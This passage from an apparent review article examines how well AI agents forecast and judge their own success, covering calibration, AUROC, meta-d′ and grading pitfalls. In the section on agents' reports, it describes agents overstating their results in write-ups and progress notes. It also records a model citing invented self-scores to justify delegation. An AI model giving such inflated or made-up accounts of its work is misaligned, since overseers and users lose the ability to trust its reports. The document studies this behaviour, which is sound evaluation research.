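| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | factor of 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | factor of 2.6 |

The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones. Much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, which a user could correct by dividing the forecast by three. Working for a set time is a different skill from predicting how long a task will take. When the researchers told Astra how long to work, it typically missed the target by a factor of only 1.18.

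The agents could say how long a finished run had taken, but mainly because the record contained clock readings. On 23 finished runs, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.4.

Forecasts of computing cost err in the opposite direction. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected 500 software repair tasks and estimated how many tokens they would use on each repair. All eight estimated too low, and the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39. The models did worst on input tokens, which make up most of the cost because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

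Models overestimate how long they will take but underestimate how many tokens they will use, so they are not generally optimistic. They may overestimate time because they learn durations from text about people, who work more slowly. They do allow for some of this difference. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, two agents estimated that a skilled professional would need three to four times as long as the agents themselves.

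In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for new estimates as a task progressed. They first recorded complete runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run, one turn at a time, to the model that produced it. At every turn, the model had to give a range for the resources it would still need or declare the task impossible. Using replays kept the resources spent on estimating separate from those spent on the task. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the ranges were too low more often than too high.

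The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that would fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Yet Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule saves tokens despite the models' general optimism because a single "impossible" is enough to stop a run.

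An agent's forecasts of its own resource use need a simple baseline. In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues used one that assumes resource use will continue at its average rate so far. The models' forecasts were usually more accurate than this baseline for storage space, but often were not for money. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a more elaborate baseline, which predicts the remaining tokens from the calls an agent has already completed, without querying a language model.

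### What agents write about their results

Agents also assess their work in progress notes and final reports, without being asked for a probability. Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a method for training language models that matched a recently published human method they hadn't seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

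This evidence comes from one invention and two models, but other tests show the same tendency. *ResearchGym* (2026) follows an agent that was trying to improve how a learning system reuses past experience. Late in the run it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state", when its average score was about 17 and the method it was supposed to beat scored 3,395. Each of its hopeful remarks came after it had changed the code or started a job, before it had any new results. In *OWE-Bench*, 89% of the runs contained the agent's own estimate of its score, and those estimates were 25 points too high on average. In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its solution would not work on new cases, but the estimates in those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

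An overstated report is harder to interpret than an overconfident probability, because the agent may have misjudged its results or may have judged them correctly and described them too favourably. An examiner can find out which happened by asking, in a new message, for the probability that each main claim would survive an independent check. If the agent gives a low probability to a claim it has just made without reservation, the fault is in its reporting.

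### Faults in the design

Tests of self-forecasts can make agents look worse than they are. Hidden tests sometimes reject a patch that does what the user asked, for instance because they require a particular function name, and the examiner then counts justified confidence as overconfidence. This could explain part of the gap that Kaddour and colleagues found, but hardly all of it. GPT's average forecast was 73% and 35% of its patches passed, so for the forecast to be right, the tests would have to reject more than half of all valid patches. Examiners can estimate how often tests reject valid patches by having people read a sample of the failures. They should also ask the agent about the exact outcome they will mark, because a good forecaster would often give "Will the hidden tests pass?" a lower probability than "Is this patch correct?"

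Most of these studies also ran each task only once per model, which is enough to measure average overconfidence but makes a low AUROC for predictions made before the work hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 20% chance on the rest, and knows which are which. Its success rate is 35%, like GPT's, but its AUROC is only 0.66 because the outcome of each task still depends partly on chance. GPT's 0.62 could therefore be close to the best possible, or far from it if the same tasks succeed every time. Repeated runs would show which. This explanation doesn't apply to a low AUROC after the work, when the patch exists and either passes or fails.

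Repeated runs also show what an agent's confidence during a task is based on. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, notes that confidence at a given step can be right because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. In recordings of a small agent playing text games and shopping online, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. To isolate the agent's view of how an attempt is going, Hathidara compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. After training, the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder.

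The remaining problem is low success rates, which make the same stated confidence look more inflated. Benchmark builders prefer hard tasks, and some select them by testing the models. Cole and colleagues kept 26 of about 400 candidate tasks, rejecting any on which a leading agent scored within a third of the maximum.

Selection of this kind can make a calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent gives 60% to each of 100 tasks that look alike to it, and can do 60 of them. If a benchmark keeps the 40 it can't do and only 10 of the others, the agent succeeds on 20% and appears overconfident by 40 points. Low success rates don't explain all overconfidence. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues balanced the tasks so that each model could do half, and the models still expected to succeed on more than half. But an agent's overconfidence on a hard benchmark is a poor guide to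 how overconfident it will be on ordinary work. To measure that, an examiner should draw tasks from the work the agent will do, including the easy ones.

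## Separating self-assessment from ability at the task

Hard tasks make agents look more overconfident and can also make them look worse at telling their successes from their failures. AUROC, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates the two, tends to rise with ability even when the agent's self-assessment has not improved.

Suppose two agents each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The first knows 20 of the answers and guesses the other 80, while the second knows 80 and guesses 20. Each gets half of its guesses right. Both know exactly when they are guessing, and they give high confidence to the answers they know and low confidence to the rest. Their self-knowledge is equal, but the second agent has an AUROC of 0.94 and the first has only 0.67, because two-thirds of the first agent's right answers were lucky guesses.

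If these were two versions of the same model, a developer could easily mistake the higher AUROC for better self-monitoring. Measures of metacognitive efficiency reduce this risk by comparing each agent's discrimination with the best possible at its level of task performance.

### Evidence, threshold and d′

Psychologists usually make this comparison with signal detection theory, a model of how an observer decides between two possibilities. For example, an agent might have to judge whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. In this theory, reading the sentence gives the agent some amount of evidence that it was written, represented as a position on a line. Written sentences tend to fall further to the right than spoken ones, but both kinds vary, so their positions form two overlapping bell curves. The agent sets a threshold on the line and answers "written" for everything to the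 right of it, so it makes a mistake whenever a sentence falls on the wrong side.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). The examiner can't observe the evidence but can calculate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of written sentences that the agent calls written, F is the share of spoken sentences that it wrongly calls written, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. An agent with an H of 84% and an F of 16% has a d′ of about 2. If it lowered its threshold for saying "written", H might rise to 93% and F to 31%. With equal numbers of spoken and written sentences, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%, but its d′ would still be about 2. So d′ measures how well the agent tells the two kinds apart, separately from any bias towards one answer.

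Evidence near the threshold could easily have come from either kind of sentence, while evidence further away more strongly favors one kind. An agent that makes full use of its evidence is therefore more confident the further the evidence lies from the threshold. In the theory, such an agent is called an ideal observer, and its AUROC depends on d′. The table assumes a threshold midway between the curves and a finely graded confidence scale.

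| d′ | Success rate | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

### Meta-d′

Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-d′, which Lau developed with Brian Maniscalco. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the agent's confidence ratings. The examiner counts how often the agent gave each level of confidence to its right and wrong answers, and a program searches for the d′ that makes those counts most likely.

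Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, the examiner can compute the ratio meta-d′/d′, often called the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the agent's confidence reflects all the evidence that went into its answers. Fleming and Lau take a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence was lost between the answer and the confidence rating.

Suppose one agent has a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 0.8, and another has a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.2. On a fine confidence scale, their AUROCs would be about 0.63 and 0.69. The second agent's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is only 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the first. An ideal observer would reach an AUROC of 0.66 with the first agent's d′ and 0.80 with the second's, so the first agent is closer to its maximum.

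The second agent is the better choice for a user because it is right more often and gives better warnings. The ratio matters more to a developer because it suggests that the second agent has evidence about its mistakes that its confidence doesn't yet reflect, while the first would have to get better at the task before its confidence could improve much.

### Three models on three tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to three models from 2025: GPT-5 with medium reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning off, and Mistral Medium. In task A, the models judged whether a passage from a collection of labelled sentences was positive or negative. In task B, they judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and in task C, whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models gave a confidence from 1 to 5 with each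 answer. Each model judged 20,000 passages in task A, where mistakes were rare, and 10,000 sentences in each of the other tasks.

| Task and model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| A: DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A: Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B: GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| B: DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
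| B: Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| C: GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| C: DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| C: Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios were clearly below 1. Even the highest, Mistral's 0.90 in task A, had a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.93.

AUROC and the ratio lead to different conclusions about how a model's self-assessment varies between tasks. GPT-5's ratio was almost the same in tasks A and B, but its AUROC fell from 0.87 in task A to 0.73 in task B, which looks like a large drop in self-knowledge. Its d′ also fell, from 3.24 to 2.31. Across all nine combinations, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

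AUROC and the ratio can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek in task A had a higher AUROC than Mistral in task B (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean attribute Mistral's lower AUROC to its lower d′, but that probably explains less than half of the difference. Ideal observers with these models' meta-d′ values would have AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77 on a fine confidence scale, a gap of 0.06 instead of 0.14. Outside task A, Mistral used little more than two of the five confidence levels. This produced many ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5 but in principle leave meta-d′ unchanged.

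When the models did the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly agreed about which was better. They could still disagree about the size of the difference. In task C, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.27 above chance and DeepSeek's was 0.07, which makes GPT-5 look about four times as good. The ratios were 0.83 and 0.71, too close for the researchers to say whether the difference mattered in practice. GPT-5's big advantage was in spotting the missing word, where its d′ was more than twice as high. (A second set of experiments in the paper tests whether models move their threshold when one kind of mistake becomes more costly.)

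### What the ratio assumes

Meta-d′ requires a task with two possible answers, and most agent tasks have more. Writing a software patch or answering "Who wrote this novel?" provides no pair of curves from which to calculate d′. An examiner could show the agent two patches, only one of which works, and ask the agent to pick the working one and state its confidence. That would measure how well the agent assesses its judgment of patches, which may differ from how well it assesses its own attempts to write them.

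The method also assumes that the evidence forms bell curves of equal width. The agents at the start of this section break this assumption because they either know an answer or guess. The one that knew 80 answers was right 90% of the time. Under signal detection theory, an ideal observer with that success rate would have an AUROC of 0.86. The agent's AUROC was 0.94, so its ratio would be above 1. Dayan (2023) discusses a model of this kind in *Metacognitive Information Theory* and concludes that d′ is an incomplete measure of how an observer decides. Language models answering factual questions may be closer to this know-or-guess pattern than people judging faint images are.

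Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that a ratio above 1 can also mean the agent learned something after it answered. For example, a coding agent that submits a patch, runs a test and then states its confidence has information it lacked when it chose the patch. An examiner who sees a ratio above 1 should therefore check what the agent could do between answering and stating its confidence.

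Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested whether 17 measures are independent of ability, using data from people making two-choice visual judgments. AUROC was 2.3 standard deviations higher for the easiest images than for the hardest, and meta-d′ was 2.5 higher. The ratio meta-d′/d′ was only 0.2 lower, so dividing by d′ removes most of the effect of ability and slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ works less well, since the difference fell by 0.6 standard deviations. The ratio also depends somewhat on overall confidence, rising by about 0.3 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them look more confident.

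He still considers the ratio a good default if the examiner also reports other measures. He recommends at least 100 trials per participant, or 400 for comparing individuals. He also recommends a d′ above 1, because dividing by a d′ near zero makes the ratio unstable. Small errors in the data can matter too. When he shifted 2% of the ratings by one point, always in the misleading direction, the average meta-d′ in one dataset fell from 1.14 to 0.98.

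*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) shows the danger of a low d′. Cacioli ran the same Llama model on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one compressed to save memory. The ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four subjects in the compressed format (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54). AUROC for that subject barely changed (0.71 and 0.68) and was the highest of the four in both formats. Every d′ in the comparison was below 0.9.

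Cacioli concludes that the ratio depends on the number format, but the ratio may have been unreliable. In his earlier study of this model, also in the compressed format, science had the lowest ratio of the four subjects, at 0.79. On the new questions in the same format, science had the highest, at 1.35. Because of the earlier result, he had given the model extra training on science, which produced no detectable improvement in meta-d′. The questions were also open-ended, with no d′ in the usual sense.

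### A measure for open questions

For tasks with more than two possible answers, an examiner can ask how much an agent's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether it is right. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For an agent with success rate q, it is

U(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is 1 bit when q is 50% and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The examiner calculates it once for the overall success rate and once for each level of confidence, and averages the second set according to how often the agent used each level. The difference is the information that confidence carries about correctness. Dividing it by the overall uncertainty gives

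information score = (overall uncertainty − average uncertainty once confidence is known) / overall uncertainty.

Agent B from the earlier 100-task example succeeded on half its tasks, so the overall uncertainty about whether it succeeded on a task is 1 bit. It succeeded on 80% of its high-confidence tasks and 20% of its low-confidence tasks, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty in each group. Knowing its confidence therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.28 bits, so its information score is 0.28. Agent A, which said 50% every time, scores zero.

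Dayan, who proposed this measure, applies it to a volunteer's judgments of which way faint striped patterns were tilted. Of 998 answers, 855 were right, including 415 of the 420 high-confidence answers and 440 of the 578 low-confidence ones. The uncertainty about whether an answer was right is 0.593 bits. Knowing the volunteer's confidence reduces it by 0.094 bits, or a fraction of 0.16, which is the score. Low confidence was a poor sign of a mistake because most low-confidence answers were also right.

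The information score doesn't assume bell curves and, like AUROC, is unaffected by calibration. However, it also doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with success or failure. B would still score 0.28 if it swapped its two numbers and was most confident about the tasks it usually failed. An examiner should also report AUROC, which would fall below 0.5 in that case.

Small samples inflate the score because chance alone makes success rates differ between confidence levels. The permutation baseline described earlier corrects for this. If an agent succeeded at half of 100 tasks, shuffling the outcomes would give an average score of about 0.007 if it used two confidence levels, as B did, and about 0.07 if it used ten.

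The information score still depends on ability. In a two-choice task, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would score 0.06 and one with a d′ of 2 would score 0.19, although both make full use of their evidence. Dayan's second version divides the score by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would have, and in the human data it agrees closely with meta-d′/d′. But it needs a d′, so, like meta-d′/d′, it is restricted to two-choice tasks. Fitousi (2025) argues in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* that even Dayan's original measure doesn't readily apply to tasks with several alternatives. An examiner can still calculate the original score whenever answers are right or wrong, but open questions lack a standard for how high it should be at a given level of ability.

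For open questions, it isn't clear which way ability would distort the comparison. Lucky guesses are rare when there are thousands of possible answers, so they put a weak model at less of a disadvantage. A strong model may look worse at self-assessment because its remaining mistakes are hard to notice.

### A finding that came from the grader

Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* has had two major corrections, and both are useful warnings. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven randomness settings, giving 224,000 answers. The confidence measure was the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

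The first version reported meta-d′/d′, although the questions had no two-choice structure. To fit the method, Cacioli treated "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus, with confidence as the evidence. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio stayed near 1 by construction. The remaining differences between models followed the relative widths of their confidence distributions for right and wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.95), so they did not measure metacognitive efficiency.

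The second version replaced the ratio with the information score, which reversed the order of the models. On both sets of questions, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with no exceptions among the four models. Mistral, with an accuracy of 42.7%, scored 0.33, while Gemma, with 60.0%, scored 0.14. Cacioli cautiously suggested that the better models' mistakes might be harder to detect.

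Much of the pattern came from the grading program, which required each reply to match an accepted answer exactly or very closely. A reply such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" could fail where "Canberra" would pass, and the most long-winded model lost the most marks. The third version also accepts replies that contain a correct answer. The table gives each model's average information score over the four subjects that appear in both versions.

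| Model | Accuracy, first grading | Information score, first grading | Information score, corrected grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 42.8% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 54.3% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Mistral fell from first place to third, while the other scores barely moved. The rank correlation between accuracy and information changed from −1.00 to −0.80 on the main set of questions and from −1.00 to 0.00 on the other set. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence of a relationship.

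The grading error probably affected both measures. Marking long correct replies as wrong lowered a model's accuracy. If long and short replies also differed in their average token probability, that probability would have helped predict which replies the program rejected, and this would have raised the information score. The model's confidence would then have seemed to track its knowledge when it partly tracked the length of its replies.

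Grading errors unrelated to confidence instead make an agent's self-assessment look worse. If a grader marked a random fifth of Agent B's successes as failures, B's AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 and its information score from 0.28 to 0.19. A faulty grader can therefore make agents look better or worse.

The corrected results still contain grading errors. People checked another 630 replies without knowing which model had written them, and found that 18.4% of those the improved program still rejected were right. That rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. After the correction, accepting only the more confident half of a model's answers still raised accuracy, from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. The improvement was larger for models with higher information scores.

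Other tests have had similar trouble with rule-based grading. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested its graders on 330 answers whose correct grades were already known. A rule-based program graded 63.3% of them correctly, partly because it had no category for answers that made no choice. Each of the seven language models used as judges graded at least 96.7% correctly, and six made no mistakes. A separate audit found that some answers had been graded on only their first 2,000 characters.

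Before calculating any measure of self-assessment, an examiner should have people regrade a random sample of each agent's accepted and rejected answers without seeing the agent's name or confidence. If the grader's error rate differs between agents, or between long and short replies, the examiner should fix the grader first.

### Simpler controls

An examiner who can't use meta-d′ can compare agents at the same success rate. Psychologists do this by adjusting a task's difficulty until everyone gets about the same share of answers right. For AI agents, the examiner can give the stronger agent harder tasks, using separate pilot runs to choose them. If the examiner chose tasks based on the runs to be scored, chance results in those runs would bias the comparison.

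With matching, the agents no longer do the same tasks, so the examiner loses the paired comparison that makes small differences detectable. Users also can't learn from the result which agent would give better warnings on their own work, where the agents' success rates would differ.

Evaluators have to equalise success rates by giving the stronger agent harder tasks, rather than by randomly discarding some of its successes. Discarding successes would leave AUROC the same on average, because AUROC compares successes with failures and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

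Sometimes the models being compared already have similar accuracy, so no matching is needed. The two models that Damani and colleagues trained with different rewards had nearly equal success rates, so ability can't explain the large difference between their AUROCs. A developer who changes only how a model reports its confidence can often make the same kind of comparison, as long as accuracy stays about the same.

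Another option is to sort tasks into several difficulty levels and plot each agent's AUROC against its success rate at each level. If one agent's curve is higher across the range of success rates that both curves cover, that agent discriminates better at the same success rate. This method uses all the tasks but divides them into small groups. With 20 successes and 20 failures in a group, the standard error of an AUROC is around 0.09.

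An examiner can also give several models the same set of answers to rate. Each model sees the same successes and failures, so differences in their own success rates can't affect the comparison. But the models are reviewing someone else's work, and a model that is better at the task can still be a better reviewer because it can solve the problem itself.

Matching agents on success rate also doesn't show what each agent's confidence is based on. Two agents may both succeed on 60% of their tasks, but one may have a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks while the other has tasks of similar difficulty. The first can get a much higher AUROC just by basing its confidence on how hard each task looks.

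## Separating self-knowledge from knowing which questions are hard

Suppose a language model has to name the capital of France and the release date of a minor video game update. It gives itself a 95% chance of getting the capital right and a 20% chance of getting the date right, and it gets the capital right and the date wrong. Its confidence was higher on the question it answered correctly, but someone who had never used the model could have given the same two numbers. Kadavath and colleagues worried in 2022 that their P(IK) predictions might likewise reflect only how hard questions are in general.

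Surface cues are features of a question, such as its length or topic, from which anyone could guess its difficulty. Privileged access is information about itself that a model can use but an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. The difference matters most to someone choosing between models. If a company sends each question to whichever of three models reports the highest confidence, and all three estimate difficulty in the same way, it will mostly choose the model that tends to report higher confidence, regardless of accuracy.

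### Three controls

An examiner can adjust for surface cues statistically, by checking whether confidence still goes with success among questions that look alike. With a single cue z, the partial correlation between confidence x and success y is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose confidence and success have a correlation of 0.30, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with how short the question is. The partial correlation is then (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.07, so most of the apparent self-knowledge came from question length. The weakness of this control is that it removes only the cues the examiner thought to measure.

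Comparing models doesn't require a list of cues. If model A's confidence reflects something particular to A, it should predict A's results better than it predicts model B's.

The examiner can also train the tested model, A, and a second model, B, on the same record of A's right and wrong answers, then have both predict A's results on new questions. If A has privileged access to its own knowledge, it should predict them better than B. But B may predict them better just because it is more capable, so the examiner has to repeat the test with B's answers.

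### The Delegate Game

Animals can't report their confidence, but researchers can let them skip tests they find hard. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for language models. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's right answers. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and which of them the teammate got right.

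Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model first answered all the questions in a separate baseline test. A model with accurate self-knowledge should then choose to answer the questions it got right and pass on the others.

To adjust for surface cues, he used the question's topic, its length, its share of non-letter characters and, depending on the question set, the type of answer or a human difficulty rating. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he also asked the model what share of college-educated people would know the answer.

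After these adjustments, many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3. With a correlation of 0.3, a model that got half the questions right and kept half of them would have been right on 65% of the questions it kept and 35% of those it passed on. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, although newer models generally did better.

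An unsure model can guess correctly, so whether an answer was right is only a rough guide to how sure the model was. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's token probabilities in the baseline test, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers. With the same adjustments, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The decisions seem to draw on something related to the model's uncertainty, even though the token probabilities were a mediocre guide to correctness, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75.

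Surface cues often influenced the decisions at least as much as the model's own knowledge did. Of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

As a result, most models played badly. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team ever scored higher than its stronger member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer facts. Some models rarely passed questions to their teammate, even when the teammate had a perfect record. When the prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its decision with a made-up score for itself, such as 22% before passing a question to its teammate and 64% before answering one.

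Ackerman also tested whether the game could produce its result without any self-monitoring. In the ordinary version, the model replies with either an answer or a letter meaning "delegate", so a highly probable answer might leave little probability for that letter. He ran another version in which the model first outputs only its choice to answer or delegate. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

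He acknowledges that his controls may have missed some surface cues, and that developers may have trained models to recognize the kinds of question they are bad at. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the experiments, gives a maximum of 0.32 on a similar measure before any adjustment for cues. The models and methods changed between the two reports, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the adjustment may not have lowered the scores much. It would help to know whether one model's decisions also predict another model's baseline results. If GPT-4o's choices predicted Grok 3's right answers as accurately as its own, they would reflect a shared sense of which questions are hard.

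### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model gets a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. The prompt states that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and instructs the model to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording around a question has changed. For comparison, Ackerman ran a version in which the prompt says that the earlier answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. The score is

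(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (100% − change rate in the neutral version).

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but the best changed only about half as many answers as they should have. Choosing at random from four options would have changed 75% of the answers, well above any model's rate.

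A model could also raise its score without knowing what it would say, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these in the models whose token probabilities were available. A model choosing at random would do no better than chance on the questions it had previously got wrong. A model picking implausible options would rarely switch to the option it had ranked second in the baseline test. A model adding noise would have more spread-out probabilities than before. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all these checks on both multiple-choice sets.

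This is evidence that some models can use knowledge of what they would answer, which is different from knowing whether that answer is right. But the checks don't exclude a simpler explanation. Most people and models choose the most tempting option, so a message that an earlier answer was wrong hints that this option is wrong. A model that took the hint would switch to the next most plausible option, whoever had given the earlier answer. Ackerman could test this by telling the model that the hidden answer came from someone else.

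### When one model is confident and another is not

Moran and Whiting compared models directly, using 20 models and six benchmarks. Their measure, pairwise calibration, takes four steps for each pair of models:

1. Ask A and B whether they can answer each question, and record 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. Have both models answer, and record 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. For each question, subtract B's confidence from A's and B's result from A's.
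4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of differences.

The correlation is positive if A tends to do better than B when A is confident and B isn't, and worse when B is confident and A isn't. If covariances are used instead of rank correlations, it is easy to see what the measure rewards. Writing c for confidence and r for results, the covariance of the differences is

cov(c_A, r_A) + cov(c_B, r_B) − cov(c_A, r_B) − cov(c_B, r_A).

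This is positive only if, on average, the models' confidence follows their own results more closely than each other's. A shared sense of which questions are hard adds equally to all four terms and cancels out, as long as the models are equally good and equally willing to say yes.

The effect of question difficulty doesn't cancel out if one model is stronger than the other. In this invented example, both models rank the questions in the same order of difficulty, and each predicts roughly how far down the list it can answer correctly.

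| Questions | A says yes | B says yes | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 medium | yes | no | yes | no |
| 30 hard | no | no | no | no |

Whenever model A is confident and model B isn't, A does better, so pairwise calibration is perfect. But neither model's confidence reflects its particular strengths and weaknesses, such as being good at chemistry and poor at geography.

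In the real data, the average correlation was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on the MATH set of competition problems. These correlations are small but larger than chance would produce. Among pairs with similar success rates, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, where reasoning models were solving the problems first, as described earlier.

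On the general-knowledge questions, a single ranking of difficulty shared by the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. The shared ranking wasn't very accurate. It correlated at 0.59 with the corresponding ranking of the models' actual results, but at only 0.23 after excluding questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

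Moran and Whiting found that the share of the 20 models answering yes usually predicted a model's success better than that model's own confidence, measured with the repeated questions described earlier. This consensus was the better predictor in six of seven cases and practically level in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 from the consensus and 0.62 from Haiku's own confidence. This doesn't prove that Haiku's confidence contains no private information about its ability, because averaging 20 models' answers also removes a lot of noise. A better test would be whether adding Haiku's confidence to the consensus improves the prediction.

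### Training a second model on the same record

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether answers to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were right. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each on Qwen's record of right and wrong answers and, separately, on Llama's. In one version the models saw only the question, and in the other they also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROC on new questions.

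| Predictor | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, answer shown | Llama's results, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Given only the question, the models averaged 0.755 when predicting their own results and 0.743 when predicting each other's. With about 3,500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Given the answer as well, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

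Xiao and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which Llama and Qwen each predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The AUROCs are better evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been at least as accurate as either model.

Without training, models also had no advantage in judging their own answers. Five smaller models judged their own answers and one another's, with an average AUROC of 0.69 in both cases. The strongest judge, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers of each of the other four models better than its own.

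If self-knowledge adds little, a record of many models' results may be more useful than a record of one model's. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 after training on its own record alone. The combined record contained eight times as many examples, which may explain much of the improvement. In a version that saw only the chosen answer, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3% when the name of the model being predicted was left out. Information about a particular model therefore helps, but another model can learn it from that model's record.

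### A signal that agreement may hide

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like this can miss privileged access. Pairs of the three models they mainly studied, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On those questions, anything that predicts B's success also predicts A's, so B can do well without any information specific to A.

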